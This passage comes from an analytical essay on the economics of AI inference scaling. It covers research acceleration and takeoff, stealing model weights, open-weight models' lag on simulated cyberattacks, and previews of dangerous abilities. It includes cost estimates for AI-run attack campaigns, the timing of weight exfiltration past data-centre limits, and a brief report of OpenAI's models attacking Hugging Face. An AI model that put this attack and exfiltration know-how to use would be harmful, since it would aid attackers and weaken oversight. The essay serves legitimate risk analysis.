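The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to train models to find out whether it works. With six times as many agents and the same chips for experiments, each agent could run only a sixth as many tests.

Spending data support this. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for work other than final training runs, and Epoch AI found a similar pattern at Chinese companies. Experiments also made up most of the cost in METR's NanoGPT test.

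Some ideas can be tested only at great expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others which found that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company can train on more compute. Cheap experiments would then miss many of the most useful ideas. The pattern may have a less discouraging cause, however. Researchers expected their training runs to grow, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for different ones.

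One reply to the objection is that a company can also use the redirected chips for experiments. In the example above, let a be the factor by which agents increase and x the factor by which experiments increase. The table compares giving all the customers' chips to agents with the best division between agents and experiments, under three assumptions about how well agents and experiments can replace each other. The table leaves out human researchers and the problem of finding suitable clusters.

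| How agents and experiments combine | Research output | All customer chips to agents | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent needs a fixed amount of experiments | Smaller of a and x | 1.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Each can partly replace the other | 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/x) | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Each can replace the other more easily | √(a × x) | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |

In the first row, extra agents are useless on their own, and the company does best by doubling both agents and experiments. In the last row, it does best by giving most of the freed chips to agents. If the company divides the chips well, the experiment bottleneck only reduces the gain from 2.5 times to 2 times. But if the redirected chips could run agents and not experiments, the bottleneck could remove the gain. So the objection's strength depends on how much of the customer fleet can run useful experiments.

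The other reply is that agents can make better use of each experiment. They can check the code before a run starts, stop a failing run sooner, and think more carefully about what to test. When thinking takes little compute relative to experiments, a company has good reason to reorganise its research this way. Some useful work also needs few large experiments, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrite of OpenAI's serving code. Such savings may run out quickly, though. If code already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, further work can at most double its speed.

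*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a harvesting robot that can reach only the low branches of an apple tree. By this analogy, a very large number of agents would quickly finish the easier AI research, then contribute little until someone built a more capable agent.

Nobody has measured how well agents can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of human researchers and experimental compute to estimate how well each can replace the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

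### Would faster research keep getting faster?

Redirection would matter most if the research it paid for produced better AI researchers, who then did still faster research. Cunningham and colleagues call it "self-sustaining acceleration" when this process can speed up progress in AI without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

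return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become when research inputs increase. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year.

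They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises 2.7-fold, or 15 points when it rises tenfold. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

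They then compare this threshold with reports from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

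Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this that the feedback is not currently strong enough to sustain itself. They say even 9% is probably too high, since the staff were judging their own productivity and labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. Their evidence therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

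Below the threshold, redirection would still bring a lasting but limited gain. If the company kept its customers' chips for good and research effort rose 2.4-fold, as in the example, then with a return to research of 1 its algorithms would eventually become about 2.4 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. At the usual threefold improvement a year, that is a lead of about ten months. With feedback at 9% per point, each gain in efficiency would produce a further gain about 0.6 times as large, so the total gain would be about 2.5 times the first. The lead would grow to roughly two years, but this would take years. A company that returned the chips after a month would gain only a few weeks.

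A second method in the paper connects the threshold to the division of compute. It estimates the response of research effort to capability as

γ × S,

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running internal agents, and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies of the old one. Older studies suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 on this index. At 0.3, the response reaches the threshold if internal agents account for 51% of research spending. At 0.15, even 100% is just too little.

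Internal agents probably account for much less than half of research spending today, but their share could exceed half if a company gave them its customers' chips. The formula assumes that the company has chosen the most productive mix of people, agents and experiments. If it instead runs so many agents that too few chips are left for their experiments, S rises without a matching rise in what better agents can contribute. The values of γ also come from the 2023 study behind Ord's exchange rate, and that study predates reasoning models, so the 51% is very rough.

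Any acceleration might also be narrow. Agents improve fastest at work with a clear score, such as making code run faster, and Cunningham and colleagues think progress could accelerate there while abilities that are harder to test lag behind. Human researchers may still be needed to choose which questions to pursue, and with six times as many agents, each researcher would have six times as much work to direct and review.

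In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They suggest an easy way to learn more about the experiment bottleneck. AI companies could ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone brought almost no gain, adding agents from the customer fleet would also bring little unless chips for experiments came with them.

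## Does the advantage pass from those who hold the weights to those who hold the compute?

A company can get more out of a model it already has by moving chips from serving customers to research. Anyone else who obtained the model, by theft or as a free download, would need their own chips to do the same. Inference scaling might therefore make a model's weights (its parameters) less valuable and chips more valuable, because users need the extra compute again for every task.

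### What a thief saves

In the first version of his essay, published by Forethought, Ord imagined training compute staying at GPT-4's level while inference per task grows 100-fold. Someone who steals such a model saves only the cost of training it. Ord noted that this cost was falling about fourfold a year, so a training run that cost $1 billion would cost $250 million a year later and about $60 million after two years. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost far more than the training at the scale on which leading companies run their models.

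The saving depends on how many tasks the thief wants to do. Let T be the cost of training, c the cost of running the model on one task and n the number of tasks. The developer pays T + n × c in total and the thief pays only n × c, so the thief avoids a share of the cost equal to

T ÷ (T + n × c).

The table uses an invented training cost of $1 billion. It compares a model that needs $0.50 of inference per task with one that needs 100 times as much.

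| Tasks | Share of the cost avoided at $0.50 a task | Share avoided at $50 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 99.95% | 95% |
| 20 million | 99% | 50% |
| 200 million | 91% | 9% |

Long reasoning makes stealing a model much less attractive to someone who wants to run a business on it, but makes almost no difference to someone with only 1,000 tasks, the exception Ord added in his revised version.

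Ord makes a similar argument about open-weight models. A developer that gives a model away has paid the training cost for every user. If most of the cost moves to inference, users have to pay it themselves. Open models would then be less useful to them, but would also spread dangerous abilities less widely.

Having the weights avoids the cost of training, and it also frees the user from the developer's controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block requests and ban users. The developer permanently loses these controls once the weights are public, and would also lose them over a stolen copy. A criminal might therefore be willing to pay the full price of inference for a model that nobody else can monitor or shut down.

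### Are smaller models easier to steal?

Kidd expected inference scaling to make model weights easier to steal but less useful to the thief. If long reasoning replaces size, leading models will have fewer parameters than they otherwise would. One proposed defence limits how much data can leave the data centre where the weights are stored, and a smaller file would get past such a limit sooner. But a terrorist group that stole the model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much work out of it, and a rival with more chips could still outcompete a government that stole it.

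The best open models are still large. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. If a data centre limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 280 days to copy a model of that size and 28 days to copy one a tenth as large.

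Open models currently trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so after 280 days the stolen model might be no better than one that anyone can download for free. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the time to 140 days.

A model this large is also hard for a small group to run. The weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company could rent these chips, but few individuals own that many.

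### Depth and breadth

A shortage of chips limits breadth (the number of tasks an actor can attempt) more than depth (the compute it can use on each task). When returns are log-linear, the chance of solving a task depends on the compute used on that task, not on the actor's total compute. An actor with a hundredth of a rival's compute can therefore use as much on each task as the rival does, but can attempt only a hundredth as many tasks.

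AISI illustrates the effect of the token budget with a model that solves 5% of its tasks at 2 million tokens per task and 30% at 50 million. The table applies those rates to a large actor that has enough compute to use 50 million tokens on each of 1,000 tasks, and to two smaller actors.

| Compute | Tokens per task | Tasks attempted | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 million | 1,000 | 300 |
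| One twenty-fifth | 50 million | 40 | 12 |
| One twenty-fifth | 2 million | 1,000 | 50 |
| One hundredth | 50 million | 10 | 3 |
| One hundredth | 2 million | 250 | 12 or 13 |

The smallest actor still has a 30% chance of solving any task it chooses to attempt with the full budget. It would solve more tasks by using less compute on each, but mostly easier ones.

A large fleet does help on a single problem if the owner can run many attempts in parallel. In the earlier example, the fleet could run 35,000 attempts of a million tokens each at the same time and finish in 2.8 hours. With a hundredth of the chips, the same attempts would take about 12 days, which is a serious disadvantage in a race but not for someone who can wait two weeks.

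### What a deep run costs

Prices from July 2026 show how cheap long inference runs have become. AISI used developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens. The 50-million-token figures below assume cost is proportional to the number of tokens.

| Model | Access | 100 million tokens | 50 million tokens | 50-million-token runs for $10,000 |
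|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $42.50 | 235 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open | $46 | $23 | About 430 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.60 | About 16,800 |

These prices are in line with what AISI paid for its earlier runs with a 50-million-token limit. The open models were also cheaper on tasks that both models in a pair always completed. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

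At these prices, almost any organisation and many individuals can afford full depth on a few tasks, but full depth on many tasks is expensive. An attacker who used Opus 4.6 to make ten attempts of 100 million tokens each against every target would spend $8,500 to attack ten companies and $85 million to attack 100,000. The cheapest open model would cut the cost of the larger campaign to $1.2 million, but it got much less far in AISI's simulated attacks.

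### Which harms and benefits need breadth?

Some of the worst misuse requires only depth on a single task, such as Ord's example of a biological weapon, or a break-in at one valuable network. A shortage of chips offers little protection against either. It does more to limit harms that require a large amount of AI work, such as fraud against millions of people or the hostile population of AI systems that Karnofsky describes.

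Defenders often have to search many programs, while an attacker can search fewer programs more deeply because one weakness is enough. A company that wants to find every weakness in 5,000 programs would pay about $210,000 for one 50-million-token run on each with Opus 4.6. However, a repair to widely used software protects all its users, so its maintainers can pay for the search once on everyone's behalf. Defenders can also start searching with the best closed models before open ones catch up.

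Open weights can help defenders too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Depth can also be enough when people can share the benefit. If someone spends $10,000 to solve an open problem in mathematics and publishes the proof, nobody has to pay for it again. Tutoring, medical advice and office work need breadth, because each person needs separate answers. But much of that work gains little from long reasoning, as AISI found on its medical test, so open weights keep most of their value for these ordinary uses.

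Ord's argument is strongest for work that needs both depth and breadth, such as large software projects, long cyber campaigns against many targets, and AI research. An actor with the weights but few chips is at a real disadvantage in such work.

### How far behind are open models?

Stealing a closed model's weights is worth less if an open-weight model is nearly as good. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its capabilities index by an average of four months and 8 points. An 8-point gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

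The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight.

In July 2026, AISI put the lag of open models on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

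On the short tasks, AISI raised the token limit from the 2.5 million per attempt in its main comparison to 50 million. Each open model still matched the same closed model as before, so the lag in months did not change. If compute mattered more than weights, the larger budget should have helped open models catch up.

The same lag between models can mean a larger difference in ability at high token budgets, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. At the rates in AISI's time-horizon results, a model five months behind would have about half the leading model's time horizon with 2.5 million tokens per task, but less than a third with 50 million.

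AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, jointly tested models with up to 100 million tokens (AISI and CAISI, 2026). On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven of ten.

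If Kimi K3's chance of success is 10% and its attempts are independent, it would need about nine to eleven attempts to match a single attempt by those models. An actor with ten times the compute could then make up for the weaker weights. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for that rate. Failed attempts on a real network could also alert its defenders, whereas the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm.

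Compute could not make up the whole difference on another test. Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, while the leading American models succeeded in 20 on average. Someone planning that kind of attack would still have good reason to steal a leading model's weights.

A rough calculation converts open models' average lag behind closed ones into extra inference. At 15 points on Epoch AI's index for each tenfold increase in training compute, a gap of 8 points corresponds to about 3.4 times as much training compute. On Ruiloba Portilla's figures, a tenfold increase in training compute is worth 14 to 25 times as much inference, so an open model would need about four to six times as many tokens to match the closed one. GLM-5.2's tokens cost about half as much as Opus 4.6's in AISI's test, so at that ratio the user would pay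 two to three times as much in total.

This works only while the open model's score still rises with extra tokens, and better weights can also make each extra token more useful. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of agents.

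These results also matter for laws that regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi notes that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1's reported performance with about a third of the training compute that triggers the European Union's strictest rules, and proposes testing models at the largest inference budget they will have in use. Ruiloba Portilla considers thresholds still workable because models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

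### Three ways around a shortage of chips

Those who can't afford the compute for a new ability can wait for its price to fall. If the ability needs 100 times the usual inference and costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, it would reach today's usual price in two to three years. Ruiloba Portilla estimated a much faster median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of running one set of benchmarks. At that rate the wait would be about 13 months, but his estimates varied widely with the score he chose.

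Lower prices help people who run the next open model more than someone who runs a stolen one, because almost all the decline Zhu measured came from new models. A thief with last year's weights benefits from cheaper chips and more efficient serving code, but needs newer weights to get the rest of the savings.

Someone who buys a few hundred runs through a company's website is already renting chips, and someone with their own copy of a model can rent them from a cloud provider. Ord expected renting to be hard to control, because inference can be spread over many data centres. He concluded that export controls on chips, monitoring of data centres and rules requiring providers to identify customers would become less effective. A provider can still refuse a customer who wants a large part of its fleet for months, so renting solves the problem of depth more easily than the problem of breadth.

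**Learning from a rival's answers.** A company can also distil a rival's model without stealing anything, by buying its answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The fleet in the earlier derivation could generate 4 billion tokens in 19 minutes and 100 billion in eight hours, so either would be a small part of a large provider's output.

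Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation reduces the compute a company needs several-fold, but does not make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Smaller student models perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The student's developer still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning.

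Other writers are more sceptical of distillation's importance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that answers from leading models are a very good starting point for training a model to reason, but not the main cause of Chinese companies' progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help companies catch up faster, but says the cases Anthropic reported had very mixed effects.

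A seller can also keep some abilities out of its answers. A US government adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks, since Anthropic blocks advanced cyberattack requests. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber training.

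### Countries with many chips and countries with few

The United States has the most to gain if breadth becomes more important. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. This gap has not yet left Chinese models far behind in capability. Epoch AI found that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

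For any single problem, China can therefore use a model several months behind the best and give it as many tokens as an American company would. With a tenth of the compute, it could not run as many research agents or serve as many customers. Epoch AI expects the research agents to matter more over time. Companies with more chips can use the best models more heavily to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of chips stays the same. As of April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect had been noticeable at most.

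Epoch AI also thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two main obstacles. American export controls make it more expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and the software for Chinese chips is less reliable than Nvidia's. China could get around part of the shortage by renting or smuggling chips. Anthropic likewise argues that Chinese laboratories have enough talent but too little compute, and that distillation and loopholes in export controls have kept them close to their American rivals. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in stricter controls.

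Countries with few chips can also afford long runs on selected problems. At the July prices, $10 million a year would buy a government about 640 runs of 50 million tokens every day with Opus 4.6, or about 1,200 with GLM-5.2. That would be enough to study a crop disease, search important public software for weaknesses or plan a serious cyberattack. Giving 100,000 public employees the $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was spending on agents in August would cost far more, at $15 billion for a year of 250 working days.

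Such a government might prefer open weights even when a closed model is better. As AISI notes, the company that made an open model can't change or withdraw a copy that someone else is already running. But if the government rents chips abroad, the provider or its home country can still cut off access.

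## How sudden could capability gains at deployment be?

Whether a new ability arrives suddenly depends on what you measure, because buyers with a lot of compute may be able to use it long before most people can afford it. One measure is the difficulty of the hardest task that anyone can get done, which may increase greatly within days. Another is the amount of work that AI systems do, which may rise sharply. A third is what people outside the AI companies know, since they may learn all at once about an ability that has existed for months.

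Any of these can happen without the others. A large price cut on an existing model causes a jump in volume but adds no new ability. A company that privately solves a famous problem has made a jump in ability, but outsiders don't know about it until the company publishes.

Inference scaling makes the initial jump in the volume of AI work smaller, because companies start with few AI workers for tasks that need long reasoning. It also makes progress between model generations somewhat more gradual, since users can get part of the next model's ability by spending more on the current one. But ability can now jump between releases, because the owner of a finished model can raise its inference budget at any time. AISI got a sevenfold gain in time horizon on cyber tasks by using 20 times the tokens, with no new training. How inference scaling affects what outsiders know about a model's ability depends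 on whether the company sells its most expensive setting or keeps it private.

### An expensive run as a preview

In 2024, Zoellner argued that running a current model with much more inference compute than usual can preview what a later model will do in an ordinary run. If GPT-5 were to be trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute, for example, researchers could find out what it might do by testing GPT-4 with 100 times the usual inference compute. Dangerous abilities would then first appear in expensive runs of a model that researchers already knew well.

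Testing an older model with extra compute would be safer than testing a new one. A newly trained model may have dangerous abilities, and its developer has not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests, so testers who ask it to design a biological weapon don't know what it can do or how it will behave. They know how an older model usually behaves, so they can ask it for a design (but not for help building it) and allow far more compute than an ordinary user would. Zoellner expected that if the older model failed, the next model would also fail at its ordinary compute setting. He thought this method would work best on problems where checking a solution is easier than finding one.

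Zoellner's example assumes that inference compute can replace training compute one for one, which overstates the effect of extra inference. By Ord's 0.7 rule, matching 100 times more training takes about 720 times more inference. A tester who used only 100 times more inference would preview the capabilities of a model with about 25 times the training compute.

The preview could still give a long warning. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as it did from 2020 to 2024, a training run 100 times larger than the original would come almost three years later. Testers could in principle run the preview as soon as they had the original model.

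This argument does not require progress to be slower. Several readers pointed out that extra inference makes advanced abilities available earlier, and preferred to call the effect "smoother" or "more gradual". One thought the process of AI systems improving their own successors might still take only months, which most people would consider sudden.

### When the preview fails

One reader objected that no amount of inference could make GPT-2, a model from 2019, solve AIME problems. Zoellner answered that GPT-2 had never been trained to reason at length. The reader thought that training it to do so with less than half of its original training compute had less than a 5% chance of raising it to GPT-4's level.

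Another reader, comparing models to people, argued that if one person solves a problem in a month and another fails after 20 years, another 20 years will probably not help. Zoellner replied that doubling the time is a small step on a logarithmic scale, and that nobody has ever thought about a problem for thousands of years. Human experience still covers a wide range, since a 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, 40,000 times the length of a two-hour attempt. Ord's Forethought essay on logarithmic charts similarly compares training to giving employees more years to acquire skills, and inference to giving them more time on each task. More time may not help an employee who lacks the skill.

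A preview, which runs an older model with far more inference compute than usual, is much more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If the older model designs a working weapon, a later model will probably be able to do so with less compute. If it fails, the ability may be far away, or the older model's performance may have stopped improving just below what the next model can do with an ordinary amount of compute.

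Some previews of this kind failed in 2026. In METR's NanoGPT test, older models made no progress with the same budgets that newer models used to beat the human record. At least five of the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra repeatedly failed to solve were solved within weeks. More attempts with the older systems at the same budgets would probably have given little warning of either result, though much larger budgets might have given more.

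The preview also gives less warning if a capable model works quickly. One reader expected a model to solve a hard problem either faster than people or not at all. If so, people would not see years of slow, partial progress before a dangerous ability appeared. An owner with enough chips could have the result within days of starting the work.

A third reply was that an expensive AI might discover a design for a much cheaper one. A developer could spend heavily on running a reasoning model to search for a design that needs a hundredth of the compute. With log-linear returns, a 100-fold saving gives the same gain as about 6.6 doublings of compute on every task. The developer could use the saving to make the AI more capable, or to run 100 times as many AI workers at the old level of ability.

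Known savings from AI research are much smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's work on OpenAI's serving code cut costs by 20%, and making a system 100 times cheaper would take about 21 successive savings of that size. But a new design could cut costs that much in one step, so this is weak evidence against a sudden discovery. One reader suggested building very efficient chips that run only today's kinds of models, so that a new design would have to start on slower, general-purpose hardware. This barrier does not exist now, because the leading companies' chips are mostly general enough to run and train many designs.

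### Did o3 preview later models?

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per task. This looks like a clear preview of an ability, shown publicly at a price almost nobody would pay, although the cheaper product did not match it at first. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* that ARC Prize found the released o3 did worse than the version it had tested earlier.

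On other tests, cheaper models did catch up. GPT-5.6 Luna caught up with o3 on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5.2 caught up with o4-mini on FrontierMath. Anyone who saw the earlier results could reasonably have expected those abilities to become cheap, but could not have predicted exactly when.

These comparisons start with a score that an older model had already reached, so they cannot show whether every new ability appears first in a high-compute run. Testing that also requires taking a new model's abilities and checking whether its predecessor showed any sign of them.

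The ARC-AGI chart in Ord's Forethought essay on governance allows a rough check of how sudden gains can be. Depending on the setting, o1 scored 25 to 32% and o3 scored 76 to 88%. The lowest o3 score was therefore 44 points above the highest o1 score, while o1's own scores varied by only 7 points. Ord used the chart to show no plateau over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but that range covers several models. The largest increase came with a new model, and o1's scores across its settings would have been little help in predicting it.

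The expensive o3 result previewed what cheaper models might later do, but expensive runs of o1 had not previewed o3's capabilities.

### Abilities that ordinary tests miss

A model can surprise outsiders even after they have tested it, if they ended the test too soon. AISI warns that as token prices fall, more people can afford large token budgets, so an ability that a capped test missed may come into wide use without any change to the model. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is also trying to find the smallest budget at which a model's capabilities stop growing, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

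Better predictions would make previews more affordable, but predictions work only while the curve follows a pattern researchers understand. They also require access to the model, and AI companies can run their unreleased models at budgets outsiders cannot match.

OpenAI surprised outsiders in July 2025, when an unreleased model scored 35 out of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model that used substantial inference compute. The Decoder reported that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of the year at under 20%, though their criteria were slightly stricter. The released models that forecasters had seen were not a good guide to what OpenAI had in development.

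The same thing happened several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that in May the company found a disproof of an Erdős conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model. In August, about a month before it released Astra, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of the model. It claimed that each cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

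### Eighty-eight hours on a famous problem

In September 2026, OpenAI put a very large number of agents to work on a few problems at short notice. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down and had been open for about 90 years. Im (2026) reports in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 parallel agents, running an internal model it called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

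OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). It also cited a "step change" in its internal model's performance. OpenAI's agents reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal proof. OpenAI announced the result three days later.

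OpenAI did not need to interrupt service to its customers to run these agents. If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours at $15 an hour each, the rate for Astra's successful runs on the Erdős problems, they would have cost about $13 million. The internal model may have cost more or less per hour, and some agents may not have run the whole time. Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* reports that two rival mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, estimated the compute cost at about $15 million. That would be about 3% of what OpenAI spent on compute during those 88 hours, based on its planned spending of $50 billion for the year.

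How much the compute contributed to the result is much less clear. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex heavily, and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Even if the denial is true, OpenAI had heard that a solution might exist, which is a good reason to spend more on a problem and may be a hint about where to look.

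A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the formal proof did not match the written argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thought the formal proof probably solved the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can approximately solve.

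The average published result used about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every attempt used that much, the 4,000 attempts would have taken 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each group of results. The failed attempts may have used much more or less, but this is still very little compute compared with 10,000 agents working for days.

Most of these results therefore seem to depend more on a better model than on a huge budget for each problem. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI claimed in September to have resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. If that is accurate, the model's ability jumped during training, and the release of hundreds of results on one day then caused a jump in knowledge.

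Much of this remains unverified. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and only about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A formal proof shows that the argument is valid, but not that the result is new or important.

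The claims about how the model worked are harder to check than the mathematics. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but did not disclose the prompts or how much compute it used on each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) described the model as not yet public on 29 November, almost three months after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

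### How quickly can outsiders check?

Outsiders can learn about a claim long before they can judge it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. It shared the 1,147-page proof with only five outside physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they accepted the result based on its formal version, though they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the official prize problem specifically excludes the kind of existence the proof establishes.

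Checking can also be very fast. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line formal proof with several proof checkers the next day. It also notes that the abilities behind such proofs may not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming.

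Mathematics is a favourable case for disclosure because a company can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it. If a private run finds serious weaknesses in widely used software, publishing the details could help attackers, so the company has a good reason to keep them secret. Outsiders might then learn about the ability only when the software is patched or attacked.

### Takeoff models that include inference

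A takeoff is a period when AI speeds up its own progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff measures progress largely in compute. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes it, AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, perhaps 1%, then 5%, then 50%. Once AI can do 100%, its owner can run millions of instances.

In Davidson's model, extra inference compute can also replace some training, up to a limit. AI can therefore automate a task earlier than training alone would allow, but doing so uses more of the available chips. The speed of takeoff then depends on both what AI can do and how much of that work the chips can support.

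Suppose a company's research programme needs the work of 1,000 people, 100 of whom do the hardest tasks. The company's chips can run 5,000 AI workers with ordinary inference, but each worker on the hardest tasks needs 100 times as much compute. After assigning 900 AI workers to the easier tasks, the company has enough compute left for 41 on the hardest ones, so people must still do the work of the other 59.

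At the roughly 9-fold yearly growth in workers derived earlier, the company could automate the whole programme in a little over four months. If its fleet grew 2.5-fold a year and costs stayed the same, this would take about ten months. The high cost of inference prevents a sudden change on the first day, but full automation still follows within a year in both cases.

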